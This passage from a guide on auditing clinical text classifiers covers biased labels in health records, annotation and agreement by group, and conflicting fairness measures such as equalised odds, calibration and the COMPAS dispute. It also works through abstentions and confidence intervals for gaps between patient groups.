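Annotators can only label what is in the patient record. In emergency departments in the United States and Israel, staff recorded pain scores less often for women than for men, according to BFHU's *Sex Bias in Pain Management at Emergency Rooms* (2024), a press release about a study of more than 21,000 patient records. If the label "severe pain" depends on a recorded score, annotators will miss severe pain more often in women than in men.

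The wording of notes can also differ between groups. Beach, Harrigian and colleagues (2025), in *Racial bias in clinician assessment of patient credibility*, searched 13 million notes from one American health system for language that cast doubt on the patient, such as "claims", "insists" or "poor historian" (someone who gives an unreliable account of their illness). After adjustment for factors including insurance, some diagnoses and hospital department, the odds of finding such language were 29% higher in notes about Black patients than in those about white patients. The odds were 15% lower for Asian patients and about the same for Hispanic patients. Fewer than 1% of notes contained these terms, so they would affect few labels directly, but the researchers believe that subtler expressions of doubt are more common.

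These patterns vary between settings. *Words Matter*, a study of mental health records, found no significant association between stigmatising language and ethnicity or gender, but did find one with the writer's profession. *Examining Linguistic Differences in Electronic Health Records for Diverse Patients With Diabetes* (Bilotta, Tonidandel and colleagues, 2024) found more negative adjectives in notes about Black patients, but wording varied more between physicians than between patients. Before the analysis, the researchers had to remove two physicians who had written 17% of the notes. An auditor should therefore count how many people wrote each group's notes, because an apparent difference between ethnic groups may come from one or two people who wrote many of them.

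Models can detect differences that people do not notice. For *Write It Like You See It* (2022), Adam, Yang and colleagues removed explicit mentions of race from nurses' notes about nearly 58,000 Black and white patients in Boston and New York, then trained models to predict each patient's race. Given notes about one Black and one white patient, the best model identified which was which 83% of the time in Boston and 78% in New York, compared with 50% for guessing. Forty-two physicians who read some of the Boston notes identified the patient's race correctly 54% of the time.

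Some of the clues were medical, such as sickle cell disease, which is more common in Black patients. More worryingly, "pale", "reddened" and "bruising" suggested a white patient, although nurses should record these signs in everyone. Removing the 25 most revealing words for each race reduced the Boston figure only to 73%.

Adam and colleagues ran a simulation to test whether such clues could lead to unfair decisions. They invented treatment decisions that favoured white patients and trained a model to reproduce them from the redacted notes, without giving it anyone's race. The model learned part of the bias in these labels. When eligible white patients received treatment 10 percentage points more often than eligible Black patients in the labels, the model recommended it about three points more often for white patients. When the gap in the labels was 30 points, the gap in the model's recommendations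 was nearly 10 points.

*Artificial Intolerance* tested whether wording alone affects recent models. Nine models chose treatments for invented patients after reading notes that contained the same medical facts in neutral or stigmatising language. A single stigmatising sentence shifted their choices significantly, often towards less treatment. The wording had a much larger effect than the patient's stated name, age, gender or race. The effect on a classifier's labels could be smaller than on treatment decisions, but the result is a good reason to compare how staff write about each group.

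Re-reading a note cannot recover what its writer left out. If a nurse does not record bruising on a patient with dark skin, the annotators and the classifier will all label the note as showing no bruising, and the audit will count the classifier as correct. The auditor needs evidence from elsewhere, such as a photograph or a later examination. For a triage tool, the auditor can check how many patients whose messages were labelled routine went to an emergency department within 48 hours, though this will miss patients who could not get there.

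Labels based on measurements do not depend on annotators' opinions, but they exist only for people whom staff measured. Campbell, Bose and Masino (2024), in *Conceptualizing bias in EHR data*, defined childhood obesity by recorded body mass index. Of 49,694 matched pairs of children, only 4,843 had the necessary measurements. Differences in records do not always put minority groups at a disadvantage. The study's models performed somewhat better for African American children, possibly because the most informative diagnoses were more common in those children's records.

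### A label that measures the wrong thing

The best-known case of a badly chosen label comes from American software that worked on insurance claims, not free text. Health systems used it to choose patients for programmes offering extra nursing and appointments. It was meant to find the people with the greatest health needs, but the manufacturer had trained it to predict the cost of each patient's care. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) showed the effects of that choice.

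The researchers studied 6,079 Black and 43,539 white patients at a large academic hospital, which automatically identified patients for the programme if their score was above the 97th percentile. At that threshold, Black patients had an average of 4.8 chronic conditions and white patients had 3.8, so Black patients had to be sicker to qualify. Black patients made up 17.7% of those above the threshold. When the researchers simulated replacing healthier white patients above it with sicker Black patients below it, until the patients at the margin were equally healthy, the Black share rose to 46.5%.

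An audit that used cost as the reference label would have found little wrong, because Black and white patients with the same score later had roughly the same costs. But care for Black patients cost $1,801 a year less than care for white patients with the same number of chronic conditions. The researchers suggest several reasons, including difficulty getting to appointments, lower trust in the health system and discrimination. The bias arose even though the software did not receive the patient's race.

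Changing the label greatly reduced the bias. Obermeyer and colleagues trained models in the same way but with different labels. Black patients made up 14.1% of the highest-risk group when the label was total cost and 26.7% when it was active chronic conditions. The manufacturer repeated the analysis on 3.7 million patients and found that Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than white patients with the same scores. A label that combined health with cost reduced this excess by 84%, to 7,758.

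A triage classifier would have a similar problem if its developers defined an urgent message as one that led to a same-day appointment. Patients who need an interpreter or cannot answer the phone at work may be less likely to get a same-day appointment, even when they are just as ill. The auditor should write down what the health body wants to know and what the label records, then check whether equally ill patients from different groups are equally likely to receive that label. If they are not, the health body needs a different label, because more careful annotation will not remove the bias.

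### An annotation procedure

Once the label itself makes sense, a careful procedure can prevent or reveal many other mistakes.

| Step | Main cost | What it cannot catch |
|---|---|---|
| Write definitions with examples | A few meetings and a trial on about 100 texts | A definition that measures the wrong thing |
| Have two people label each text independently | Twice the reading time | Mistakes that both people make |
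| Hide identity details where the task allows | Removing the details and checking the result | Clues in style or content, and facts missing from the record |
| Report agreement for each group | Very little once each text has a group label | Texts on which annotators agree but are wrong |
| Have a third person settle disagreements | A senior clinician's time | Texts that both annotators got wrong |
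| Have experts re-read random samples of agreements and disagreements | Many hours of expert reading, especially for rare labels | Facts that nobody recorded, and biases the experts share |

The definition of stigmatising language can greatly affect how much of it a study finds. Beach and colleagues found language that doubted the patient in fewer than 1% of notes, whereas *Efficient Detection of Stigmatizing Language in Electronic Health Records via In-Context Learning* cites a study that found stigmatising language in 43% to 59% of several types of hospital note. Much of this difference probably comes from what each team counted. A definition therefore needs examples of what counts and what does not. Beach and colleagues counted "he insists he has stopped drinking" as doubting the patient, but not "he insists on being seen by a cardiologist".

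The definition of a label can also change the gap between groups. *Stigmatizing Language in Gender-Expansive Patient Records* reports results with and without counting misgendering (referring to a patient by the wrong gender) as stigmatising language. Misgendering explained a substantial part, but not all, of the higher rate of stigmatising language in the notes of gender-expansive patients, whose gender does not fit conventional categories. An auditor can report results both ways when a definition is open to dispute.

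Labelling 2,000 messages at two minutes each takes about 67 hours, or about 133 hours in total if two people label every message. If a body cannot have everything labelled twice, it can double-label a random sample from each group. Two people with similar backgrounds may misunderstand the same phrases, so it helps to choose annotators with different backgrounds. The protocol *Identifying and Reducing Stigmatizing Language in Home Health Care* assigns four people to each note, including one white nurse, one nurse from a minority group and a social worker with expertise in detecting racial bias.

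Annotators judging urgency rarely need a patient's name or ethnicity, but they often need the patient's age and sometimes their sex. Hiding these details is only partly effective. Andersson, Salander and colleagues (2008), in *Is it possible to identify patient's sex when reading blinded illness narratives?*, removed signs of sex from 81 letters by Swedish cancer patients and asked 130 students to guess the sex of each writer. The students were right 62% of the time. They also interpreted the same details differently depending on their guess. Some took a long wait to see a doctor as a sign that the writer was a man, while others took it as a sign that the writer was a woman. The researchers left out two further letters because they could not hide the writer's sex without distorting the text.

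**Agreement by group.** Percentage agreement can hide serious disagreement about rare labels. Suppose two annotators read 1,000 messages from each of two groups and agree on 95% in both. In the first group, each annotator labels 60 messages urgent, but only 35 messages get that label from both. In the second, each labels 200 urgent, and 175 get the label from both. Of the messages that at least one annotator labelled urgent, both did so for 41% in the first group and 78% in the second.

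Cohen's kappa, a common measure of agreement, subtracts the agreement expected by chance:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

Kappa is 0.56 for the first group and 0.84 for the second. Because kappa depends on how common the label is as well as on agreement, the auditor should publish the counts used to calculate it for each group.

Low agreement between annotators in one group suggests that the error rates for that group are unreliable. In a HealTAC study of Scottish brain scan reports, a text-processing program achieved an F1 score of 92% for patients aged 70 or over but 78% for those under 50. Reports on younger patients used more uncertain language, which may also be harder for annotators to label. The abstract reports agreement between annotators of 84% to 96% but does not break it down by age, so readers cannot tell how much of the gap comes from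 doubtful reference labels.

When two annotators label a text differently, the person who settles the disagreement should first read the text without knowing who chose which label. The auditor should keep both original labels as well as the final one, because they may show that one annotator consistently rates a particular group's messages as less urgent.

If experts re-read only the texts on which the classifier and a yes-or-no reference label disagree, their corrections can only turn classifier errors into correct answers, never the reverse. In the earlier example, this check would reveal the 20 extra urgent messages that classifier B found but none of the 25 that classifier A missed, because the annotators had missed those too.

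Those 25 messages are among the 1,800 that both the annotators and classifier A treated as routine. A random sample of 200 would contain only about three of them. If the experts find three, the auditor can estimate a total of about 27 (3 ÷ 200 × 1,800), with a wide margin of uncertainty. The experts can use their time better by reading a larger share of the messages that scored just below the classifier's threshold. The auditor must then record each message's chance of selection and weight the results accordingly. Each group needs its own sample, and the experts should not see the existing labels.

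### Reference labels from another language model

Using a second language model to produce the reference labels is much cheaper than paying clinicians. But as with the tuberculosis tool, the two models may make the same mistakes, which the audit would then count as correct answers. Choosing a model from a different company may not solve this. *Artificial Intolerance* tested nine models from nine developers in the United States and China, and stigmatising language in the notes shifted all of them towards less intensive treatment. Having a model first rewrite the notes in neutral language did not remove the bias.

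A model may also describe the same text differently depending on which patient characteristics it is given. *Machine-Assisted Topic Analysis of Large-Scale Health Experience Data* used a model to interpret themes from 2,177 responses to a British pandemic survey. Swapping demographic terms such as "men" and "women" systematically changed the vocabulary and emotional tone of its answers. The model was writing summaries rather than assigning labels, but the result is a good reason to withhold patient characteristics from a labelling model unless the task requires them.

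An auditor can use a model's labels more safely by correcting them with a smaller sample labelled by experts. A simple version of one such method, called prediction-powered inference, works like this:

corrected share = model's share in all texts + (experts' share in the sample − model's share in the sample)

Suppose a classifier leaves 8,000 of a group's messages unflagged, and the labelling model labels 96 of them (1.2%) urgent. Experts review a random 400 of the 8,000 and label ten (2.5%) urgent, while the model labels four of the same 400 (1.0%) urgent. The corrected urgent share is 1.2% + (2.5% − 1.0%) = 2.7%, or 216 missed messages instead of 96.

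The model's labels make this estimate more precise than one based on the experts' 400 labels alone if the model usually agrees with the experts, but they add little if it often disagrees. The correction cannot remove the experts' own biases, because it treats their labels as correct.

The auditor has to calculate the correction separately for each group. If the labelling model overlooks 10% of urgent messages from one group and 40% from another, a single correction will add too many urgent messages to the first group's count and too few to the second's. The experts therefore need to read a reasonably large sample from every group, so the labelling model saves them much less work on small groups. If a group sent only 300 messages, the experts may as well read them all.

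## Measuring errors in each group

An auditor who has a reference label for each message and a recorded group for each patient can draw up a separate error table for every group. Deciding which figures to compare is harder, because the same tables yield several measures of bias, which often give conflicting results. Most audits need about six measures, although *Critical appraisal of fairness metrics for artificial intelligence-based clinical prediction models* (Matos, Van Calster and colleagues, 2026) found 63 in the research, only 19 of them designed for health care.

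### One classifier and two groups

Suppose a classifier flags urgent messages to GP practices, and an auditor compares its results for two ethnic groups:

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| **All messages** | 8,000 | 2,000 |
| **Urgent messages** | 800 | 100 |
| Caught | 720 | 80 |
| Missed | 80 | 20 |
| **Routine messages** | 7,200 | 1,900 |
| Wrongly flagged | 360 | 95 |
| Correctly left alone | 6,840 | 1,805 |

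The classifier labels 94.5% of Group A's messages correctly and 94.25% of Group B's, so anyone comparing accuracy would conclude that it works equally well for both. But it misses 10% of Group A's urgent messages and 20% of Group B's. Accuracy hides this because at least nine in ten messages in each group are routine. Matos and colleagues advise against comparing accuracy, partly because it treats every type of error alike. (With only 100 urgent messages in Group B, chance could easily have shifted its miss rate by several points, but the example treats the figures as exact.)

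### The measures and their formulas

| Rate | Formula | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base rate | urgent ÷ all messages | 10% | 5% |
| Flag rate | flagged ÷ all messages | 13.5% | 8.75% |
| Miss rate | missed urgent ÷ all urgent | 10% | 20% |
| False alarm rate | flagged routine ÷ all routine | 5% | 5% |
| Positive predictive value | flagged urgent ÷ all flagged | 66.7% | 45.7% |

Suppliers' reports often use research terms for the comparisons between groups without explaining them. *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning* (Hardt, Price and Srebro, 2016) introduced two of the best known, equal opportunity and equalised odds. In the formulas below, P means "the share of".

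| Name | What it compares | Result in the example |
|---|---|---|
| Demographic parity | P(flagged, given A) − P(flagged, given B) | 4.75 percentage points |
| Disparate impact | P(flagged, given B) ÷ P(flagged, given A) | 0.65 |
| Equal opportunity | P(missed, given urgent and B) − P(missed, given urgent and A) | 10 percentage points |
| Equalised odds | The differences in miss rate and in false alarm rate, both of which should be zero | 10 points and 0 points |
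| Predictive parity | P(urgent, given flagged and A) − P(urgent, given flagged and B) | 21 percentage points |
| Calibration by group | P(urgent, given score s and A) − P(urgent, given score s and B), for every score s | Depends on the scores |

Some software reports equalised odds as a single number. Averaging the two gaps here would give five points, which is neither the gap in misses nor the gap in false alarms. Matos and colleagues advise against the combined figure and prefer to see both rates side by side.

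Fixed cut-offs can mislead too. In their study of bowel disease records, Stammers and colleagues treated a difference above 0.1 in flag rates, or in the share of cases caught, as a sign of bias. They accepted a ratio of flag rates between 0.8 and 1.25. In the example, the same flag rates pass the difference test (0.0475) but fail the ratio test (0.65). The share of urgent messages caught differs by exactly 0.1, so it would pass, even though the classifier misses urgent messages from Group B twice as often.

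A supplier may also report the percentage of unflagged messages that were urgent. Here it is 1.2% for Group A and 1.1% for Group B. Group B looks slightly better off because a smaller share of its messages were urgent. Staff can use this figure to judge how safe it is to leave an unflagged message until later, but it doesn't measure how likely the classifier is to catch a patient's emergency.

The make-up of the test set also affects some of these measures. Researchers often include a far higher proportion of true cases than a clinic would see. Chaturvedi, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Early Risk Prediction with Temporally and Contextually Grounded Clinical Language Processing*, paired each patient who had diabetes with a patient of similar age, gender and race who did not. This pairing makes the base rates similar across groups by design. If an auditor tested the GP classifier on 100 urgent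 and 100 routine messages from each group, its positive predictive value would be about 95% for Group A and 94% for Group B, instead of 67% and 46%. This kind of sampling distorts flag rates and positive predictive values, so the auditor has to reweight the sample to match the real mix of urgent and routine messages in each group. Miss rates and false alarm rates are not distorted, provided the auditor picks at random within the urgent and routine messages.

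### Calibration by group

Calibration applies to classifiers that give each message a score, such as a 40% chance of being urgent. A score is calibrated if about 40% of the messages that receive it really are urgent, and calibrated by group if this is true in each group separately. Suppose the classifier in the example gives only three scores and flags the top two:

| Score | Group A: messages | Group A: urgent | Group B: messages | Group B: urgent |
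|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% (flagged) | 720 | 576 (80%) | 25 | 20 (80%) |
| 40% (flagged) | 360 | 144 (40%) | 150 | 60 (40%) |
| 1% (not flagged) | 6,920 | 80 (1.2%) | 1,825 | 20 (1.1%) |

The scores are almost perfectly calibrated in both groups, so a receptionist can read a score of 40% as about a 40% chance that the message is urgent, whichever group the patient is in. But the classifier still misses 10% of urgent messages in Group A and 20% in Group B, because it gives high scores to 72% of Group A's urgent messages and only 20% of Group B's. Showing that scores are calibrated for every ethnic group therefore doesn't show that emergencies are missed at similar rates.

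Good calibration also doesn't show that a classifier separates urgent from routine messages well. A classifier that scored every message from Group A at 10% and every message from Group B at 5% would be perfectly calibrated, but its scores could not separate urgent from routine messages within either group. Matos and colleagues recommend checking calibration alongside the AUROC, which is the chance that a randomly chosen urgent message scores higher than a randomly chosen routine one, counting ties as half. The AUROC in the example is 0.93 for Group A and 0.88 for Group B. They also recommend a calibration plot for each group, because a single summary figure may not distinguish scores that are too high from scores that are too low.

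A prompted language model may return only a label, which leaves no probability to calibrate. If it gives a probability, the auditor should test that probability before relying on it. Almost all the models that Stammers and colleagues tested gave estimates that were too low at the bottom of the range and too high at the top.

### Why the measures cannot all be equal

Suppose the supplier improves the classifier until it catches 90 of Group B's 100 urgent messages, with the same 95 false alarms. Both groups now have a miss rate of 10% and a false alarm rate of 5%, so equalised odds holds exactly. But the flag rate is still 13.5% for Group A and 9.25% for Group B, and the positive predictive value is 66.7% for Group A and 48.6% for Group B.

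These gaps come entirely from the difference in base rates. In both groups, the classifier catches 90% of urgent messages and wrongly flags 5% of routine ones. Group A sends nine routine messages for every urgent one and Group B sends 19, so there are 0.45 false alarms per urgent message in Group A and 0.95 in Group B.

The general formulas, with p for the base rate, m for the miss rate and f for the false alarm rate, are:

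flag rate = p(1 − m) + (1 − p)f

positive predictive value = p(1 − m) ÷ [p(1 − m) + (1 − p)f]

If m and f are the same in both groups, subtracting one flag rate from the other leaves:

difference in flag rates = (base rate of A − base rate of B) × (1 − m − f)

In the example, this difference is 0.05 × 0.85, or 4.25 percentage points. It is zero only if the base rates are equal or 1 − m equals f. In the second case, the classifier flags urgent and routine messages at the same rate, so it is no better than picking messages at random.

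Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, rearranged the formula for positive predictive value (PPV) to show what happens to the false alarm rate:

f = [p ÷ (1 − p)] × [(1 − PPV) ÷ PPV] × (1 − m)

If two groups have the same PPV and the same miss rate but different base rates, their false alarm rates must differ. To match Group A's PPV of 66.7% with a miss rate of 10%, the classifier could make only 45 false alarms in Group B, a rate of 2.4% instead of 5%. If it still made 95 false alarms, it would have to catch 190 urgent messages to reach that PPV, but Group B sent only 100.

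Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved a similar result for scores. They asked for three things at once: calibration in each group, the same average score for urgent messages in both groups, and the same average score for routine messages in both groups. When scores are calibrated, a group's scores add up to its number of urgent messages. Writing x for the average score of a routine message and y for that of an urgent one gives:

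Group A: 7,200x + 800y = 800

Group B: 1,900x + 100y = 100

The first equation gives x = (1 − y) ÷ 9 and the second gives x = (1 − y) ÷ 19. Both can be true only if y is 1 and x is 0, which means the classifier labels every message correctly and with complete certainty.

A score can meet all three conditions only if the base rates are equal or the predictions are perfect. Kleinberg and colleagues also showed that a score can nearly meet them only if the base rates are nearly equal or the predictions nearly perfect. Yes-or-no labels allow one more useful exception. A classifier that makes no false alarms has a PPV of 100% in every group, so it can also have equal miss rates when base rates differ, though its flag rates will still be unequal.

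Some pairs of measures are compatible. *On (assessing) the fairness of risk score models* (2023) points out that a score can be calibrated in each group and also have the same AUROC in each. Some gaps between groups are also avoidable, even though it is mathematically impossible to make the groups equal on all the measures at once. In the original example, the improved classifier cut Group B's miss rate from 20% to 10% without any extra false alarms.

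### The dispute over COMPAS

This mathematics came out of a dispute about COMPAS, a program used in American courts to score defendants on how likely they are to reoffend. In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica reported that, among defendants who did not reoffend, Black defendants were nearly twice as likely as white defendants to have been rated high risk. Northpointe, which developed COMPAS, replied that a high-risk rating was equally reliable for both races.

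Both were right, because equal predictive values force some difference in error rates when the groups' base rates are far apart. Chouldechova analysed ProPublica's data on 6,150 defendants in Broward County, Florida, and found that 51% of the Black defendants and 39% of the white defendants had reoffended within two years. Lowering the false alarm rate for Black defendants to the white level while keeping the predictive values equal would have raised the miss rate for Black defendants to about 70%. Chouldechova also warned that the data recorded only the offenders whom the police had caught, so the base rates are themselves biased if police catch one group more often.

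Error measures can also disagree in hospital data. In *Validation of a Proprietary Deterioration Index Model and Performance in Hospitalized Adults* (2023), Byrd, Southwell and colleagues tested software that warns staff when a patient is likely to get worse. For patients under 60, the share of cases caught was 0.56 times the share for older patients, but the PPV was 1.56 times as high. An auditor who looked only at PPV would think the software favoured younger patients, even though it missed a larger share of their cases. Byrd and colleagues also added these two ratios to the ratio for AUROC to get one overall figure for each group. For the under-60s, that sum is above the reference value of 3 because the high PPV more than offsets the lower share of cases caught.

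### When the mix of messages explains a gap

Even the best possible classifier will usually have different error rates in different groups, because some groups send messages that are harder to classify. In *Understanding challenges to the interpretation of disaggregated evaluations of algorithmic fairness*, Pfohl, Harris and colleagues (2025) argue that equal performance is therefore an unreliable sign of fairness, and suggest also comparing groups after adjusting for the mix of cases.

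Suppose clinicians divide the urgent messages into clear ones ("crushing pain in my chest") and vague ones ("not been right since Tuesday"). In both groups, the classifier misses 5% of the clear messages and 30% of the vague ones. If 20% of Group A's urgent messages are vague and 60% of Group B's are, the overall miss rates are 10% for Group A and 20% for Group B. Reweighting Group A's results to match Group B's mix of clear and vague messages would remove the gap.

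In real data, the adjustment often removes only part of a gap. Before adjustment, the odds of a false high-risk rating from COMPAS were 2.6 times as high for Black defendants as for white ones. After Chouldechova accounted for age, sex, previous offences and the seriousness of the charge, they were still 1.7 times as high.

An adjusted comparison can also make a bad classifier look acceptable. As Pfohl and colleagues acknowledge, such a comparison cannot distinguish errors that any classifier would make from errors caused by poor training. The classifier might miss 30% of vague messages because they are truly ambiguous, or because its developers supplied few examples of them, and the adjusted figures would be the same in either case. If the audit sample leaves out some types of patient, both the adjusted and unadjusted comparisons may be wrong.

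The auditor should therefore report the unadjusted gap first. Patients in Group B still face twice the risk of a missed emergency, and an indirect discrimination claim does not depend on knowing why. The adjusted figures are most useful to whoever is fixing the problem, because here they show that work on vague messages would help Group B most.

### Choosing the main measure

Since the measures conflict, the auditor should decide which matters most before seeing the results. Otherwise it is too easy to pick whichever one the classifier passes. Chakradeo, Huynh and colleagues (2025), in *Navigating fairness aspects of clinical prediction models*, advise clinicians to look for an explicit reason for the choice. The best reason is usually based on how being flagged affects the patient.

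**Miss rates are the right comparison when a flag brings help.** A flagged GP message gets read sooner, so patients lose out when their urgent messages go unflagged. *A Decision-Theoretic Perspective on Fairness in Clinical Predictive Models* applies this reasoning to a calculator for urinary infections in children. It compares the share of infections detected in each racial group, because a child with an infection should have the same chance of detection whatever their race.

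**When a flag brings intrusion, auditors should compare false alarm rates.** A classifier might search patients' notes for signs of opioid misuse, and flagged patients might have to attend an interview before their next prescription. The main injustice is then to people who have done nothing unusual and are questioned anyway. Chouldechova analysed a simple sentencing rule that gives everyone rated high risk a longer sentence. Among people who do not reoffend, the racial gap in average sentence equals the extra time multiplied by the gap in false alarm rates.

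**If the reference labels are not trustworthy, compare flag rates.** Every other measure in the tables treats the reference labels as correct.

When a flag can bring both help and intrusion, the audit should report both error rates in its main text. A child-protection flag on a GP record, for example, may protect a child or put an innocent family through an investigation. PPV deserves more weight when each flag uses a scarce resource, such as a specialist appointment. It also affects how staff behave. If more than half of the flags on Group B's messages are wrong, as in the example, receptionists may start to take those flags less seriously.

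The report should never give the main measure alone. A supplier could close the gap in misses by flagging far more of Group B's messages, and only the false alarm rate would show the increase in wrongly flagged messages. The gap would also close if the classifier missed 160 of Group A's urgent messages instead of 80. Both miss rates would then be 20%, but nobody would be better off. Matos and colleagues suggest aiming for a minimum acceptable performance in every group instead of equality above all else. A health body could, for example, set a maximum miss rate for every group as well as a maximum gap between groups.

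### The argument over equal flag rates

Some researchers use flag rates to judge whether an attempt to reduce bias has worked. Nine of the 35 studies in the 2026 review *Strategies for mitigating artificial intelligence bias in healthcare* used measures of this type.

Hardt and colleagues object to requiring equal flag rates because a classifier can meet that requirement while treating one group very badly, and because a perfect classifier fails it whenever base rates differ. If the classifier flagged 270 of Group B's messages at random, both groups' flag rates would be 13.5%, but it would catch only about 14 of Group B's 100 urgent messages. Lowering Group A's flag rate to Group B's 8.75% would leave 700 flags for 800 urgent messages, so at least 100 patients would have their urgent message missed.

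Both objections assume that the recorded base rates are correct. Suppose instead that Group B sent 200 urgent messages and staff recognised only 100 of them. The true base rate would then be 10% in both groups, and the classifier's 175 flags would be too few to cover Group B's urgent messages even if every flag were correct. If the classifier flags the unrecognised urgent messages at the same rate as routine ones, it catches 85 of the 200 and misses 57.5%. The audit would still report a miss rate of 20%. The low flag rate, which does not depend on the staff's labels, is the only figure in the tables that suggests a problem.

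Matos and colleagues accept a version of this reply. They think measures based on errors are appropriate when the labels fairly reflect patients' needs, but flag rates are more appropriate when the labels may reflect unequal access to care. The American software used cost as a stand-in for illness, and they suggest that comparing flag rates might have exposed the problem before hospitals adopted it.

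The reply justifies examining flag rates, but it does not justify forcing them to be equal. A gap could mean that staff overlooked urgent messages from Group B or that Group B had fewer emergencies, and the flag rates alone cannot settle which. A more informative test, called conditional statistical parity, compares patients who are alike in some medically relevant way:

P(flagged, given A and x) = P(flagged, given B and x)

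Here x might be "aged over 65 with a new headache". The auditor should not choose an x that unequal treatment could have influenced, such as the number of past appointments. If Group B has always struggled to get appointments, comparing patients who have had the same number would hide that disadvantage.

Outside evidence on base rates also helps to distinguish bias from true differences in illness. The best of the locally trained models that Stammers and colleagues tested flagged women 10 to 13 percentage points less often than men. The women's odds of having bowel disease were 0.91 times the men's, a difference of only about two points when nearly three-quarters of patients have the disease. The researchers concluded that the gender bias was real, but that similar gaps between richer and poorer patients probably reflected true differences in illness. They were less sure about ethnicity,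 because the test set included only nine African patients.

### More than two labels, and errors of different severity

With three labels, the auditor makes a three-by-three table for each group and calculates what share of each true category received each label. Equalised odds extends to this case by requiring those shares to be the same in both groups for every true category.

Suppose 200 of Group A's 800 urgent messages and 25 of Group B's 100 were in fact emergencies. Clinicians and patients have agreed that labelling an emergency as routine is five times as bad as labelling an urgent message as routine:

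| Error | Weight | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emergency labelled routine | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Emergency labelled urgent | 4 | 20 | 5 |
| Urgent labelled routine | 2 | 70 | 10 |
| **Total weight** | | **320** | **140** |
| **Weight per 100 urgent or emergency messages** | | **40** | **140** |

Group B's miss rate is twice Group A's before weighting and 3.5 times Group A's after weighting. Weighting widens the gap because the groups differ mainly on emergencies. The classifier labels 5% of Group A's emergencies as routine and 40% of Group B's, but the rates are similar for messages that are urgent but not emergencies (12% and 13%).

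People who understand the consequences have to choose the weights before the results are known, because nobody can derive them from the data. The auditor should repeat the calculation with other plausible weights and report whether the order of the groups changes, for example when the 10 becomes a 6. The report should also include the unweighted counts so that readers can apply their own weights.

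Weights can also combine misses with false alarms. The only measure of this type that Matos and colleagues recommend is net benefit, calculated separately for each group:

net benefit = p(1 − m) − (1 − p)f × w

The weight w is the harm of one false alarm divided by the benefit of catching one urgent message. If a practice would accept ten false alarms to catch one more urgent message, w is 0.1. Net benefit is then 0.0855 for Group A and 0.0353 for Group B. Much of this difference arises because a smaller share of Group B's messages are urgent, so it is fairer to compare the groups after dividing each figure by the group's base rate, which is the highest net benefit possible for that group. The classifier achieves 86% of the maximum net benefit for Group A and 71% for Group B.

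With dozens of labels, as in the tuberculosis tool, assigning a weight to every possible mistake is impractical, so the auditor can instead compare the rate of harmful mistakes across groups.

When there are several groups, or groups that overlap, the auditor calculates the same error rates for each and reports all of them rather than only the largest gap, which often reflects whichever group had the fewest patients. Where there are enough patients, it is also worth checking combinations such as older Black women, because separate comparisons by age, race and sex can all look acceptable even when error rates are high for people who belong to all three groups.

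### Abstentions

A classifier that can answer "unknown" has a way of improving its error rates without catching any more urgent messages. Suppose a new version still catches 720 of Group A's urgent messages and 80 of Group B's, but now abstains on some of those it used to miss:

| Urgent messages | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Caught | 720 (90%) | 80 (80%) |
| "Unknown" | 8 (1%) | 15 (15%) |
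| Missed | 72 (9%) | 5 (5%) |

The classifier still catches a smaller share of urgent messages from Group B than from Group A, and 15% of Group B's urgent messages now wait for a member of staff to read them. But if the auditor leaves out the abstentions, the miss rate is 9.1% for Group A (72 of 792) and 5.9% for Group B (5 of 85), which makes the classifier appear to favour Group B.

Whether that wait is harmful depends on how soon the practice reads the "unknown" messages. If someone reads them within half an hour, abstaining is much safer than guessing, and Group B may be better served than Group A. If they sit in a folder until the next morning, a patient with an emergency is no better off than if the classifier had missed it. The auditor should therefore report each group's abstention rate, both among all messages and among urgent ones, and how long staff took to deal with the "unknown"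 messages. Group B's miss rate is 20% in the worst case, where every abstention counts as a miss, and 5% in the best case, where every abstention counts as caught.

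## Deciding whether a difference between groups is real

In the worked example, the classifier missed 20 of Group B's 100 urgent messages and 80 of Group A's 800. If a different 100 patients from Group B had written in, it might have missed 14 of their messages, or 27. An auditor needs to know how much the gap of 10 percentage points could vary by chance before acting on it.

### Putting an interval round the gap

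A 95% confidence interval is a range calculated by a method that would capture the true gap in about 95 out of 100 repeated audits. The simplest method, the Wald interval, adds and subtracts 1.96 standard errors from the observed gap. PSI AIMS's *Confidence Intervals for Independent Proportions in SAS*, a guide by pharmaceutical statisticians, notes that researchers still use it widely despite its well-documented poor performance. It works badly when errors are rare. If a classifier misses none of a group's ten urgent messages, the formula treats that group's miss rate as known to be exactly zero.

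Robert Newcombe compared eleven methods in 1998 and recommended a better one, according to the CBU statistics Wiki's *FAQ/BinomialConfidence/2gp*. It takes three steps.

1. Calculate the gap: 20% − 10% = 10 points.
2. Calculate a Wilson interval for each group's miss rate. With m for the miss rate, n for the number of urgent messages and z = 1.96, its limits are [m + z²/2n ± z√(m(1 − m)/n + z²/4n²)] ÷ (1 + z²/n). This gives 13.3% to 28.9% for Group B and 8.1% to 12.3% for Group A.
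3. Combine the distances between each miss rate and its limits:

lower limit = 10 − √[(20 − 13.3)² + (12.3 − 10)²] = 3 points

upper limit = 10 + √[(28.9 − 20)² + (10 − 8.1)²] = 19 points

The classifier therefore probably misses more of Group B's urgent messages, but the true gap could be as small as 3 points or as large as 19. If the auditor had only 20 urgent messages from Group B and the classifier missed four, the gap would still be 10 points, but the interval would run from −2 to 32. That interval includes zero, so the difference would not be statistically significant at the usual 5% level.

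Software can do this in one line, but the option names are confusing. The "score" option in the R package DescTools produces Newcombe's interval, while other software uses that name for a different method. Auditors can check their software against a worked example in PSI AIMS's *Confidence Intervals for Independent Proportions in R*, where Newcombe's method should give −3.6 to 17.5 points for 36 of 154 against 12 of 77.

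The interval accounts only for chance in which messages the auditor tested, not for wrong reference labels, misrecorded ethnicity or a prompted model that changes its answers when rerun.

### True cases matter more than texts

Group B sent 2,000 messages, of which 1,900 were routine and 100 were urgent. The routine messages are enough to put the gap in false alarm rates at zero, give or take about one percentage point. The gap in miss rates is uncertain by about eight percentage points either way, because only the urgent messages count towards the miss rate.

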